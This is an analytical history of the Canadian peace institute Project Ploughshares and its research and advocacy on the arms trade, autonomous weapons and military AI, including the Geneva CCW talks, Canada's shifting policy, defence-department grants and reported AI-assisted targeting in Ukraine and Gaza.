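# Project Ploughshares and its work on autonomous weapons and military AI

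## From arms-trade research to autonomous weapons, 1976 to 2015

Project Ploughshares is the peace research institute of The Canadian Council of Churches. Its offices are at Conrad Grebel University College, a Mennonite college on the University of Waterloo campus in Ontario, and its name comes from the verse in Isaiah about beating swords into ploughshares. About six staff members study the arms trade, nuclear weapons, security in outer space, climate and security, and emerging military technology, and they press governments for tighter rules in each field. Since the mid-2010s, its work on technology has focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and on military uses of artificial intelligence more widely.

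When military AI came up, the institute had spent nearly forty years finding out which weapons a government makes and sells, and using the findings to argue for restrictions. Even so, a church-backed body of its size is an unlikely home for a programme on the subject. Paul Heidebrecht, its director since January 2026, writes in *Canada in the Crosswinds* (2026), an issue of the institute's quarterly, The Ploughshares Monitor, that it has worked for five decades "to restrain the development and use of new technologies of warfare". This anniversary-year account is a little too neat, because the founders were worried about tanks and jet fighters.

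### The six-month project of 1976

In the early 1970s Ernie Regehr was working in southern Africa for the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief and development agency. According to Project Ploughshares' *Our Story*, Regehr watched newly independent countries build modern armed forces before providing schools, clinics and jobs, and often at their expense. Regehr concluded that these states would last only if they could give their citizens such things, and that military spending was using up the money for them. Later writers grouped these needs under the name "human security".

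Back in Canada, Regehr proposed a study of militarism and underdevelopment, with the international arms trade as its main subject. Murray Thomson, who ran the overseas volunteer agency CUSO, responded with comments and seed money, and the two began Project Ploughshares in 1976 as a six-month project. The Canadian Council of Churches adopted it in 1977. Conrad Grebel provided office space and a link to its new Peace and Conflict Studies programme. Project Ploughshares' *Nuclear Disarmament* recounts that the founders soon began addressing nuclear weapons too.

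*Disarming Security* (Esau, 2017), a master's thesis in history at the University of Lethbridge, is the fullest outside account of the institute's arms-trade work. Esau argues that in the 1990s the institute drew on the just war tradition, the old body of Christian and legal thought on when force is permissible, to try to move Canadian policy from national security towards common or human security. The institute objected to how the arms trade worked and to Canada's part in it, but it sought transparency and regulation rather than an end to the trade, because it accepted that states need conventional weapons to defend themselves.

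Esau credits the institute with a database on military production, criticism of the Canadian arms fair ARMX, a part in the 1991 debate on the arms-export bill C-6 and in the 1994 foreign and defence policy reviews, and help in drafting the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their imports and exports of major weapons. But Esau's source is the institute's own page of accomplishments, and "helped draft" could describe a large or a small contribution. The later dispute over light armoured vehicles for Saudi Arabia is better evidence of what the institute achieved, and less flattering. The institute was among the loudest critics of that multi-billion-dollar contract and pointed to video of Canadian-made vehicles being used to suppress protests in 2011. In 2016 the foreign ministry still justified the exports, saying it did not believe the Saudi government would use the vehicles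 to violate human rights.

### How the institute counts weapons sales

The institute's yearly tally of military sales to the United States illustrates its method. The United States is Canada's largest arms customer and the one Ottawa publishes the least about. Kelsey Gallagher, the senior researcher on the arms trade, explains in *Canada's Moon Moment*, a 2026 issue of The Ploughshares Monitor, that most of these transfers are exempt from the case-by-case human rights assessment that other exports undergo, and that the federal government does not fully report them.

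The institute gets around this by filing access-to-information requests each year for a list held by the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company that signs contracts on behalf of Canadian firms. The corporation has the list because a defence trade agreement between the two countries requires Canadian military exports to the US worth more than US$350,000 to pass through it. Gallagher supplements the results with US Treasury spending data, government announcements and press reports, then adds up the awards by supplier.

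Gallagher's article in The Ploughshares Monitor gives a record total of C$2.07 billion for the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, up 91.3 per cent from the year before. More than a third of it, about C$745 million, went to one General Dynamics business in Valleyfield, Quebec, which makes propellant for 155 mm artillery. The third-largest supplier, L3Harris Wescam, makes cameras and infrared sensors for surveillance and finding targets. In October 2025 the institute identified Wescam sensors in American airstrikes on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean. UN officials and human rights monitors described the strikes as extrajudicial killings.

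The total is less precise than its three digits suggest, because many of the awards fall under larger contracts from earlier years and the parties can amend them later. The list is also incomplete, probably by a wide margin. According to figures from the Canadian defence industry's own association, exports to the United States were as much as C$4.4 billion in 2022, more than twice the record that Gallagher reports for the corporation.

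This method only partly carries over to AI. An artillery charge comes from a factory and is sold to a buyer under a contract, but a software update can change what a weapon does without anything crossing a border. In its work on military AI, the institute has therefore relied more on governments' published policies and on attending diplomatic meetings than on counting.

### Drones, robots and the technology programme

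The institute's short history of itself gives no date or author for its first work on drones or robots. Non-governmental organisations formed the coalition Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, and the institute later joined it. Human Rights Watch (2014) lists several firsts from the following year: the coalition's first press conference in April 2013, the first UN report and Human Rights Council debate on "lethal autonomous robots" in May, and an agreement among states in November to open talks in Geneva. By 2015, the subject had a forum of a kind the institute knew well. Cesar Jaramillo, who became executive director that year, had already spoken for civil society at several UN disarmament bodies, according to the Canadian Council of Churches' *Cesar Jaramillo appointed Ploughshares Executive Director*.

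Branka Marijan leads the programme that grew out of this. She trained in the politics of conflict, not computing. She took a doctorate at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, and according to the University of Waterloo's *Branka Marijan* she had studied societies after war, the harm that conflict does to civilians, and the reform of police and armed forces. This background shows in her choice of topics. In 2019 Project Ploughshares published an explainer on killer robots under its own name and four pieces under hers, one each on autonomous weapons, technology and escalation, armed groups that use drones, and protecting civilians from remote warfare.

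*Armed drones on the Canadian military horizon*, Marijan's Project Ploughshares article on Canada's plan to buy armed drones, somewhat resembles the organization's older arms-trade work. General Jonathan Vance, then head of the Canadian military, had assured the public that approved targets and rules of engagement would govern the use of the aircraft, and that "to us, it's just another weapon". Marijan compared this assurance with a 2016 letter from the defence department to suppliers, which included scenarios for how it might use the drones. She also cited the analyst Matt Korda, who thought that Canada could end up following American practice.

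The programme produces longer reports as well as articles in the quarterly. A 2021 report examined the principles that Canada's allies had adopted for military AI. A July 2024 report, which Marijan wrote with three co-authors, dealt with middle powers and the contest over semiconductors. Middle powers are states, such as Canada or the Netherlands, with limited military strength but some influence over international rules. In February 2024 Project Ploughshares started a monthly publication, the *WarTech Frontlines Newsletter*, citing the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as the reason. The newsletter explains new military technology to a policy audience and follows the related diplomacy. In May 2024 the organisation sent the UN Secretary-General a submission on autonomous weapons.

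One senior researcher does all of this work, with help from research fellows and assistants. The operating fund for all five programmes is also modest, at C$1,046,366 according to Project Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Donations supplied 74 per cent of it and government grants 14 per cent. The defence department has been among the government grant-givers over the years. Grants from sponsors supplied only 3 per cent, although several churches are also donors, as are the Simons Foundation Canada, Mennonite Central Committee Canada and Regehr. Church influence is more visible in the management committee, where eight of the ten members represent a denomination or a church agency, from the Anglicans to the Quakers.

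Jaramillo left the institute on 1 June 2025, and a temporary leadership group took over. On 1 January 2026, Heidebrecht became only the fourth director since 1976, under an agreement between the Council and Conrad Grebel. The Canadian Council of Churches' *Dr. Paul Heidebrecht appointed as Project Ploughshares Director* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to strengthen the institute's "organizational health and sustainability". The post is half-time and runs for up to two years. Conrad Grebel employs Heidebrecht, who spends the other half of the week running the college's Centre for Peace Advancement. An unnamed donor has paid for the added capacity. The new director's job is to repair the institute's finances and governance and to find a long-term leader, and Heidebrecht has said he will leave the research to the researchers.

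The summer 2025 issue of The Ploughshares Monitor (2025) listed eight staff besides the director, and the summer 2026 issue listed six. In March 2026 the institute hired a fundraising consultant. The spring 2026 issue singled out the Simons Foundation for thanks, but the summer issue omitted the line without explanation.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Someone launches it with a stored target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and it strikes when its sensors detect a match. The person who launched it knows roughly what kind of thing it will attack, but probably not which object or human being it will hit, or when and where. This is the main objection that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the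 laws of war, raises in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Such a weapon can work without AI, but the ICRC is concerned that AI makes its behaviour even harder to predict, especially when the same input can produce different outputs.

An ordinary military drone has nobody on board, but a remote pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires. If software picks the target and fires instead, the same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon, so appearance alone doesn't show whether a drone is autonomous.

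A third category, AI decision-support systems, has been harder to fit into the definition. These systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human, who formally makes the decision. An early example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department developed with technology companies. Its software sifts drone and satellite footage, and the Brennan Center reports that military leaders credit it with greatly shortening the time needed to identify and strike a target. Under the definition above, Maven is not an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike, and this would be true even if that person had only ten seconds to look.

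Campaigners therefore prefer a standard based on the human's role, meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force. Stop Killer Robots described it as the main point of common ground at the first Geneva meeting in 2014, though the coalition had an interest in finding common ground. States could agree on the phrase easily because they could read it in very different ways. A strict reading requires a human to judge each attack, which would rule out any weapon that searches an area for hours and chooses its own targets. A looser reading lets the human exercise control in advance by setting the kind of target, the area and the length of time. Much of the later argument over a treaty is about where the law should fall between these two readings.

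### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose prohibitions are set out in separate protocols. Each protocol covers a type of weapon, and member states choose which ones to join. Supporters of a new protocol often point to the fourth, which banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, and the ICRC cites it as proof that early regulation works. The comparison is limited because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, whereas a blinding laser is a single device that armies could give up with little loss.

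The CCW's members decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no state formally objects. The rule applies to the mandate for talks, the report that comes out of them, the opening of negotiations and the final text, so a single government can stop the process at any of these stages. Supporters of the rule argue that it keeps the large military powers in the talks, and that a treaty without them would leave out the states most likely to build the weapons. Critics reply that it lets those same states decide how quickly everyone else can proceed.

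Since 2017 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) has done the detailed work. Despite its name, it consists of national delegations, mostly diplomats with military and legal advisers. Organisations such as Project Ploughshares may attend and speak but have no part in the decision. The GGE can only make recommendations, and it is up to the member states to open negotiations. From 2024 its chair circulated successive drafts of possible treaty elements, known as the "rolling text". The ICRC sees these drafts as a basis for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest.

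In 2015 the CCW had no formal group on autonomous weapons. Its members had held two informal meetings of experts and would hold a third before considering whether to create one. The Arms Control Association reported that participants at the second meeting, in April 2015, generally agreed that it was important to control weapons able to find and kill people on their own, but had no consensus on how to do it. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan were among the few states that wanted a ban.

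## The campaign for a ban and Canada's answer, 2015 to 2026

Project Ploughshares joined Stop Killer Robots in 2015, when the coalition already had well-connected Canadian members. Two of the coalition's founders, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, had offices in Ottawa. Ploughshares contributed a researcher, Marijan, who attended the UN talks, spoke with delegates and wrote about the diplomacy for Canadian readers.

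Campaigners had a particular reason to press Canada because it had hosted the 1997 signing of the Ottawa Treaty, which banned anti-personnel landmines after a campaign by non-governmental groups and willing states. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, a winter 2025 article from Project Ploughshares, presents Stop Killer Robots as building on that success but says its task is much harder because autonomy, unlike a landmine, is not a single device.

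The same article wrongly credits the CCW with a protocol on cluster munitions. The convention's members tried to negotiate one but gave up in 2011, three years after other states had signed a separate ban. The actual history supports the campaign's case better than the error does, because states negotiated the bans on both landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW.

Some of the people who build the technology also supported the campaign. Clearpath Robotics, a company in Kitchener, next to Waterloo, promised in 2014 not to make killer robots. In November 2017 more than 200 Canadian AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau asking Canada to back a ban. Because so many people were lobbying for one, it is hard to say how much the institute influenced what the government did next.

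### The Geneva talks as Marijan saw them

The GGE first met in November 2017, the same month as the researchers' letter. Marijan had expected more urgency. She recalls in *Globalization MA Alumna Branka Marijan warns about the dangers*, McMaster University's account of a talk she gave there, that delegates thought of the weapons as futuristic. Some states with large, modern militaries told campaigners that they had no plans to use the technology and that researching it was a waste of time.

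At a side event during the same session, campaigners screened *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny AI-piloted drones, each carrying a small explosive charge, hunt down individual people. Marijan remembers the audience being stunned into silence, though that is weak evidence of what governments will do. Within weeks, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depended on governments mass-producing such drones, losing control of them and failing to develop any defence.

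Marijan bases her own case for rules on less dramatic failures. She asks what happens when the software misreads a scene or somebody hacks it, and who answers for the deaths. Engineers could reduce the first two risks through testing and better security, so those risks alone support regulation more than a ban. Accountability is a harder problem, because a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill someone whom no person chose to kill.

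In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles produced by the GGE, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a large group of states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States were among those opposed. Because the conference worked by consensus, it could agree only to more meetings of the GGE.

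The institute puts much of the blame on that rule. It accuses Russia of using its veto enthusiastically and says other states "quietly welcomed the cover", though it credits the talks with spreading the idea of a two-tier approach. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also observes that few states will now prohibit capabilities they see as the future of warfare. In 2017 the large militaries dismissed the subject as too remote to bother with. There may have been a short period in between when they could see the need for a ban and would have given up little by accepting one, but if so, the GGE did not reach agreement in that time.

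### Canada's 2019 pledge

Canada's position seemed to change on 13 December 2019. In his mandate letter to the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, Trudeau instructed him to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems". A mandate letter is a public list of the tasks a prime minister gives a minister. It has no legal force, but campaigners can hold the minister to it.

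The wording was also easy to satisfy, because a minister can "advance international efforts" through some diplomacy without proposing a treaty, voting for one or restricting the Canadian military. Trudeau's letter also did not define "fully", which matters even more. If the word covers only machines that operate with no human involvement at all, states would give up almost nothing under a ban, since hardly any admit to wanting such machines, but if it covers any weapon that picks its own targets after launch, the ban would reach systems that Canada's allies are developing.

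Project Ploughshares published Marijan's report "The military, AI, and why it's time to worry" in March 2019, before the pledge. After the pledge she wrote about Canada. "Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons" appeared on 28 January 2020. The report "How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons", whose title implies that Canada was behind, followed seven weeks later. In "Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons", which Project Ploughshares dates to 4 January 2021, she told the government not to leave the ban out, less than a year after announcing Canada's support for it.

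She had reason to be impatient. In August 2020, Human Rights Watch counted thirty states that had called for a ban, and Canada was not one of them. Eight days after Marijan's January 2021 article, Trudeau moved Champagne to the industry ministry. The pledge was gone from the government's stated priorities by May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney replaced the individual letters to ministers with a single letter to the whole cabinet. None of the seven priorities in that letter concerned autonomous weapons.

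### What Canada has supported instead

Canada's 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, committed the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. This wording is closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to the campaign's "meaningful human control", and it leaves the military to decide what is appropriate.

The defence department took an interest in the campaign's phrase "meaningful human control". The Government of Canada's *Funding Results*, a list of research grants, includes C$25,000 from the department for a University of Ottawa conference on trust in automated military systems in June 2017. The department's summary called meaningful human control "an increasingly important legal concept". That September it put the same amount into a Stockholm conference on Article 36 reviews, which are government checks on whether a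 new weapon would be lawful. AI and robotics were on the agenda. Both grants fit a government that sees the problem mainly as one of applying existing law.

Canada has taken much the same approach at the UN. In 2023 it joined Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE. The sponsors based their prohibitions on existing humanitarian law. For example, the articles would ban weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which are already illegal. Canada also voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024, which expressed concern and called for more discussion but did not open negotiations.

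There is a reasonable case for this position. Military lawyers can apply existing law now, without waiting for a treaty that Russia or the United States might never join. Canada also plans to fight alongside American forces, and a ban that bound only one of the two would make joint operations harder. But existing law deals mostly with whether an attack is lawful, and much less with whether a person must decide on that attack, which is the campaign's main concern.

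The institute has argued that Canada and other middle powers are well placed to broker a compromise because they have "fewer vested interests in AI-enabled warfare" and a history of bridging divides. The claim about vested interests is hard to accept given the institute's own research on the arms trade. The third-largest Canadian military supplier to the United States makes targeting sensors, so Canada has a considerable interest in how American forces find their targets.

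### From a ban to responsible use

While the pledge was still in force, the institute began a project on how Canada's allies were using military AI. The defence department funded it with C$24,200 in the 2020–21 fiscal year. The department wanted research on AI in weapons and other systems, and on the policies and best practices of allies and like-minded states. In the grant application, the project's subtitle was "Examining the responsible uses of military AI by Canada's allies". Project Ploughshares published the report, "Charting the way forward", in September 2021 with the subtitle "Examining the principles of responsible use of military AI by Canada's allies". The published subtitle is more careful because it doesn't imply that the allies follow those principles.

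A study of allies' principles helps officials write rules for systems they expect to buy, whether or not their government wants a ban. By then the department expected to buy a good deal. In its 2024 AI strategy, it set a goal of being "AI-enabled" by 2030, with ethics, safety and trust as one of five lines of work. Around the same time, it was paying the Centre for International Governance Innovation, another Waterloo institute, C$50,000 for recommendations on a policy framework for the ethical use of military AI.

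In January 2026 the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, held its annual consultation with civil society on arms control and disarmament, days after Carney had warned at Davos that nobody could take the rules-based international order for granted. Two Project Ploughshares researchers described the meeting in the spring issue of the institute's quarterly. Jessica West, who works on space security, thought the question was now how to act after a rupture in the security order, rather than how to prevent one, and she saw an opening for middle powers to bring states together.

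Marijan was less encouraged. She found officials and campaigners equally worried, and even sympathetic to one another, but felt that the urgency of the moment was "still not always immediately visible". She had made a similar complaint about Geneva in 2017. She wrote that Canada would have to spend more on diplomacy and on specialists in emerging technology, inside and outside government, to have real influence, and she doubted that the government understood how much was needed. Neither she nor West mentioned the 2019 pledge.

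The request for more specialists is sensible, though the institute employs such specialists and could gain from the spending. It is a much smaller demand than a ban, and a government could meet it in full while still opposing a treaty.

### The Defence Industrial Strategy

A few weeks later, on 17 February 2026, the government published its spending plans in the Defence Industrial Strategy. The strategy set targets of buying 70 per cent of defence equipment from Canadian suppliers within ten years, and of raising arms exports by 50 per cent. The government presented the plan as a matter of security, sovereignty and prosperity. Canada relies heavily on American equipment, and its relationship with Washington has become less dependable. A larger domestic industry would give Canada more choice, and exports would help pay for it.

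Gallagher, the institute's arms-trade researcher, raised the familiar objection that the government wants to speed up export permits but has announced no matching improvement in the human rights checks on them. Gallagher estimated for Project Ploughshares that annual exports could approach or pass C$10 billion in peak years.

Marijan and Jessica Stewart, a fellow at the Canadian Maritime Security Network, discussed the technology side in "When Everything Becomes Dual-use" in the summer 2026 issue of the quarterly. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. The strategy's promise is that public money spent on AI, robotics or quantum sensors will make the economy more productive and the military better equipped. Marijan and Stewart call this bet "not irrational" but incomplete.

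Marijan and Stewart object mainly that the government is funding innovation before deciding what the armed forces need. They ask whether the priority is watching the Arctic, sharing intelligence within NATO or deterring a major war, and find no clear answer. Without one, they argue, public money could go to technology that does little for Canada's security. Foreign companies could buy the most promising firms and take their intellectual property out of the country. They also worry that nobody will be clearly responsible when a system fails.

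They also warn more generally that military AI runs on commercial data centres, cloud services and satellites, so an enemy may treat all of these as targets. Their example is the reported drone attack on three Amazon data centres in the Gulf region on 1 March 2026, one of the first known attacks of its kind. The concern is serious, but it is a weak argument against this particular strategy. Armed forces would depend on commercial computing even if Ottawa stopped funding start-ups, and a data centre in Canada would be no safer if the government bought its software abroad.

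The article is also stronger on the problem than on rules to address it. Marijan and Stewart call for clear principles, safeguards and rigorous export controls, but they do not name a system that Canada should refuse to fund. They want tighter military priorities, yet they also want innovation policy to support climate resilience, food security and peacebuilding. A government could do both, though probably not with the same fund. Marijan and Stewart do not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, which someone who had read only Marijan's work from 2020 might have expected to be the first safeguard on the list.

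### Grants from the defence department

The defence department funded "Charting the way forward" through Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS), its programme that pays outside experts for research and events. The grant was one of nine the institute received from MINDS between 2019 and 2026.

| Fiscal year | Amount (C$) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 38,000 | Public discussions across Canada on future security challenges |
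| 2019–20 | 50,000 | Responsible behaviour in outer space |
| 2020–21 | 24,200 | Allies' use of military AI |
| 2021–22 | 45,675 | Arms control and military restraint in space |
| 2022–23 | 48,000 | Emerging technology in great-power competition |
| 2023–24 | 32,250 | Insecurity in space, from a feminist perspective |
| 2023–24 | 44,400 | Climate, peace and security in the Arctic |
| 2024–25 | 47,090 | Governing AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing with allies |
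| 2025–26 | 49,150 | The environment and national security in conflict short of open war |

The grants total C$378,765, or about C$54,000 a year. That is roughly 5 per cent of the institute's operating fund in 2024, so losing the money would hurt the institute but not close it. Three of the nine grants, worth C$119,290, dealt with AI or emerging technology. The department spent slightly more on the institute's space research.

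The 2022 grant paid for a year of research on how emerging technology might affect great-power competition over the next 10 to 20 years, according to the Government of Canada's *Emerging Technologies and the Next Great Power Confrontation*. The 2024 grant paid for a roundtable on how Canada and its allies could improve diplomacy around AI and other new technologies. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada's Leadership in a Complex World*, the department wants such grants to make public debate better informed and to improve its own ability to anticipate security challenges.

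The institute takes money from the department it criticises, but the timing of its work does not support the crude suspicion that the grants buy its silence. Marijan's article insisting on a ban appeared in the same fiscal year as the grant for "Charting the way forward", and the institute traced Canadian sensors to the Caribbean airstrikes while the 2024 grant was still running. Even the critique of the Defence Industrial Strategy is linked to the programme, because MINDS also funds the network where Stewart is a fellow.

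A subtler influence on the choice of topics is harder to rule out. Applicants have to propose projects that fit the department's list of policy challenges, and a small institute with one researcher on military AI can't easily do both the funded project and a different one. None of the nine projects was about prohibiting autonomous weapons, although the department paid for work on arms control in space. Over the same years, Marijan's writing on Canada moved from a ban towards responsible use, expertise and coordination among middle powers. One of her 2026 articles on middle powers ends with a note that MINDS supported the research. The grants may have encouraged the change, but Ottawa's loss of interest and the failure in Geneva would probably have caused it anyway.

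The institute could become more reliant on government grants. No grant to it has exceeded C$50,000, but the Government of Canada's *Targeted Engagement Grants* now lists a maximum of C$100,000 for the same kind of project. A single grant of that size would equal nearly a tenth of the institute's 2024 operating fund.

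## What the wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed in its research, 2022 to 2026

Five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Marijan's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation* (2022) called the war an "unfortunate test case" for combat with AI. She was still writing mainly about weapons that act alone. Her Russian example was the KUB-BLA, a loitering munition, or small aircraft that circles until it finds a target to dive into. She wrote that it could identify targets using AI, and she feared that a government whose campaign was going badly would deploy such weapons before they worked properly.

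Marijan gave no case of the KUB-BLA picking its own target in Ukraine, so the example showed only what might happen. Her American example was a reported use of AI. In September 2021, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, disclosed that the service had for the first time used AI to help identify a target in "a live operational kill chain". He gave few details. Marijan presumed that the target was human, and asked what data the software had used and whether it could have picked out the wrong person.

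In Kendall's example, the software helped find the target and, as far as outsiders know, people decided to fire. By 2026, Marijan's main argument was that armed forces could come to rely too much on such help from AI in their decisions and escalate conflicts as a result, a danger that her Scientific American article mentions in only one sentence.

The institute's submissions to the UN Secretary-General changed in the same direction. Its May 2024 submission was about autonomous weapons, while the next, published in April 2025, was about AI in the military domain generally. The UN had asked for views on both subjects, so the wider focus wasn't entirely the institute's choice. Two months after the second submission, Marijan wrote *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* for Project Ploughshares without any such request. It deals with Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to give military planners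 AI tools for drawing up operations at "machine speed". She called the belief that such systems alone would decide wars "technological mysticism". Unlike the killer robots she had written about earlier, Thunderforge doesn't fire weapons but helps staff officers write plans.

### Why approval is not control

Marijan had set out this standard, "meaningful human control", in her December 2024 paper for Project Ploughshares, *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. Richard Moyes, who directs the disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and later refined it with the researcher Heather Roff. They listed five conditions: the technology must be predictable and reliable, its workings must be transparent, the user must have accurate information, the user must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

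Marijan applied this to software that only advises. She took the word "meaningful" to imply that a person who simply approves what a machine suggests is not in control. Her reading extends the argument to a great deal of existing military software that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out.

She also reported objections to the standard. American officials fear that it would slow their systems down, expose existing weapons to scrutiny and help China, which they do not expect to obey it. Roff has become a critic too, and her complaint is harder to dismiss because she helped develop the idea. Roff thinks the phrase has come to mean a degree of physical control that nobody has over weapons in general, and that it can lead people to prefer an older, more destructive weapon just because a human pushes the button.

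Marijan did not directly answer Roff, although the five conditions suggest a reply. Most of them concern what the user knows and who is responsible, and an army could meet those without anyone controlling the weapon in real time. The condition that someone be able to intervene is harder to meet, and an artillery crew loses that ability as soon as it fires.

The United States prefers the term "appropriate care", and Canada and Portugal have co-chaired a working group to clarify the term. Marijan drew on Leah West, a law professor at Carleton University, who argues that military AI can comply with existing law if commanders understand their systems and refrain from using any that might break it, even when this puts their own troops at greater risk. Marijan went further and asked for limits on which decisions an army may delegate to AI, and ultimately for a treaty.

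### Svod and "The Autonomous Conductor?"

In "The Autonomous Conductor?", which Project Ploughshares published in March 2026, Marijan compares a military commander to an orchestra conductor. She fears that the conductor stays on the podium while the tempo and cues increasingly come from elsewhere.

Marijan's example from Ukraine is Svod, a system that Russia is reportedly introducing to give commanders and forward units a shared picture of the battlefield. It appears to combine, or "fuse", data from drones, other sensors, reconnaissance and soldiers' reports. Marijan relies on Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, who describes Svod as less centralised than the networks Western armed forces have tried to build. American systems are more advanced. Other analysts said Russian officers could not make decisions in time during individual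 engagements, and gave this as one reason for the new system.

Suppose Svod combines a drone video, a radio intercept and a scout's report into one symbol that marks a truck behind the front as an enemy supply vehicle. The officer looking at the screen may not know that the scout was only repeating what the drone operator said. Under pressure, people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. Marijan, drawing on the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, adds a bias towards action, meaning that people prefer doing something even when waiting would turn out better. In this example, the two biases lead the officer to order a strike on the truck.

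If the truck was carrying civilians, it is hard to say whose mistake it was. The scout reported the truck, the software merged the reports, the officer believed the screen, and a general had told everyone to use the system. Marijan argues that responsibility is blurred because each of them did only part of the job. An enemy can also exploit a connected system by feeding false data into one sensor, which can then reach every unit that shares the picture.

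Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark have observed that when a system offers a person one or a few options, it becomes difficult to choose anything else. Marijan calls the cumulative effect "cognitive compression". The human formally remains in charge but over time gets used to choosing within limits that the software has set.

Each step is plausible, but Marijan gives no case of a Russian officer who decided badly because of Svod. Her evidence is a description of the system and research on how people behave with similar systems. The comparison with the past is also less simple than the orchestra analogy suggests. Russian officers who decided too slowly from scattered reports were not necessarily careful, and a shared map might have shown some of them that the truck was civilian.

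### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The article's most concrete evidence comes from Gaza, where people reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on some targeting decisions and did little more than confirm the software's recommendations. Marijan attributes this only to "reporting from Gaza". The 20-second figure comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024.

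Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so if the target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake.

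In 20 seconds, an officer can read a name, see that the record is for an adult man and perhaps notice an obvious mismatch, but can't review the phone data behind the rating, find out whether the man's brother now has the phone, or learn who else is asleep in the house. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain. An officer can't do either in 20 seconds unless someone else has already done most of the work.

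At that pace one officer could approve 180 names in an hour. Abraham's sources said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 10 per cent wrong. If that rate held, about 18 of the 180 would be mistakes, and checking whether each target was a woman would catch very few of them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which contradicts the officers' account of the system. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack. The military's description of its rules and the officer's account of the 20 seconds could both be true if officers with a long list of names skipped the independent examination.

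The figure comes from one anonymous person's recollection, so it can't show how often officers worked that quickly or whether colleagues had studied the same names beforehand. Later accounts that repeat the claim don't confirm it. For example, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in a study of the autonomous weapons industry published in *AI*, describe oversight of Lavender and a second Israeli system, Gospel, as often a rubber stamp lasting seconds.

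### The case for speed

Very little of the evidence in "The Autonomous Conductor?" is the institute's own. The information on Svod comes from defence analysts, the two biases from academic researchers and the 20-second figure from journalists. Marijan brought these sources together and contributed the term "cognitive compression" and her years of watching diplomats discuss the subject. Relying on others' evidence is reasonable for a small institute, but it makes this work easier to challenge than the institute's arms-trade figures, which start from documents it obtained itself.

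Her opponents can also cite figures. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Software has extended the distance at which drones can recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. It also detects some decoys and camouflage that people miss, and it doesn't get tired. A drone that reliably reaches its target tank is less likely to hit a house, and an army that decides quickly may hit a rocket launcher before its crew drives it into a village.

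Marijan mentions these promises of accuracy and civilian protection but doesn't examine them closely. Her best reply would be that the figures measure whether a drone hits its target, not whether it was the right target. Speed also changes the number of strikes. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

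Better evidence could settle much of this. Investigators would need to know what the software recommended for each strike, how long a person reviewed it, whether that person ever rejected a recommendation, and who died, and to compare the results with similar strikes planned without the software. An army could also insert false recommendations into an exercise and count how many its officers catch in 20 seconds and how many in five minutes. If the counts were close, Marijan's worry about time pressure would look exaggerated, but if officers caught far more in five minutes, it would be hard to call the 20-second approval a safeguard. Armed forces hold most of the data and have little reason to publish it.

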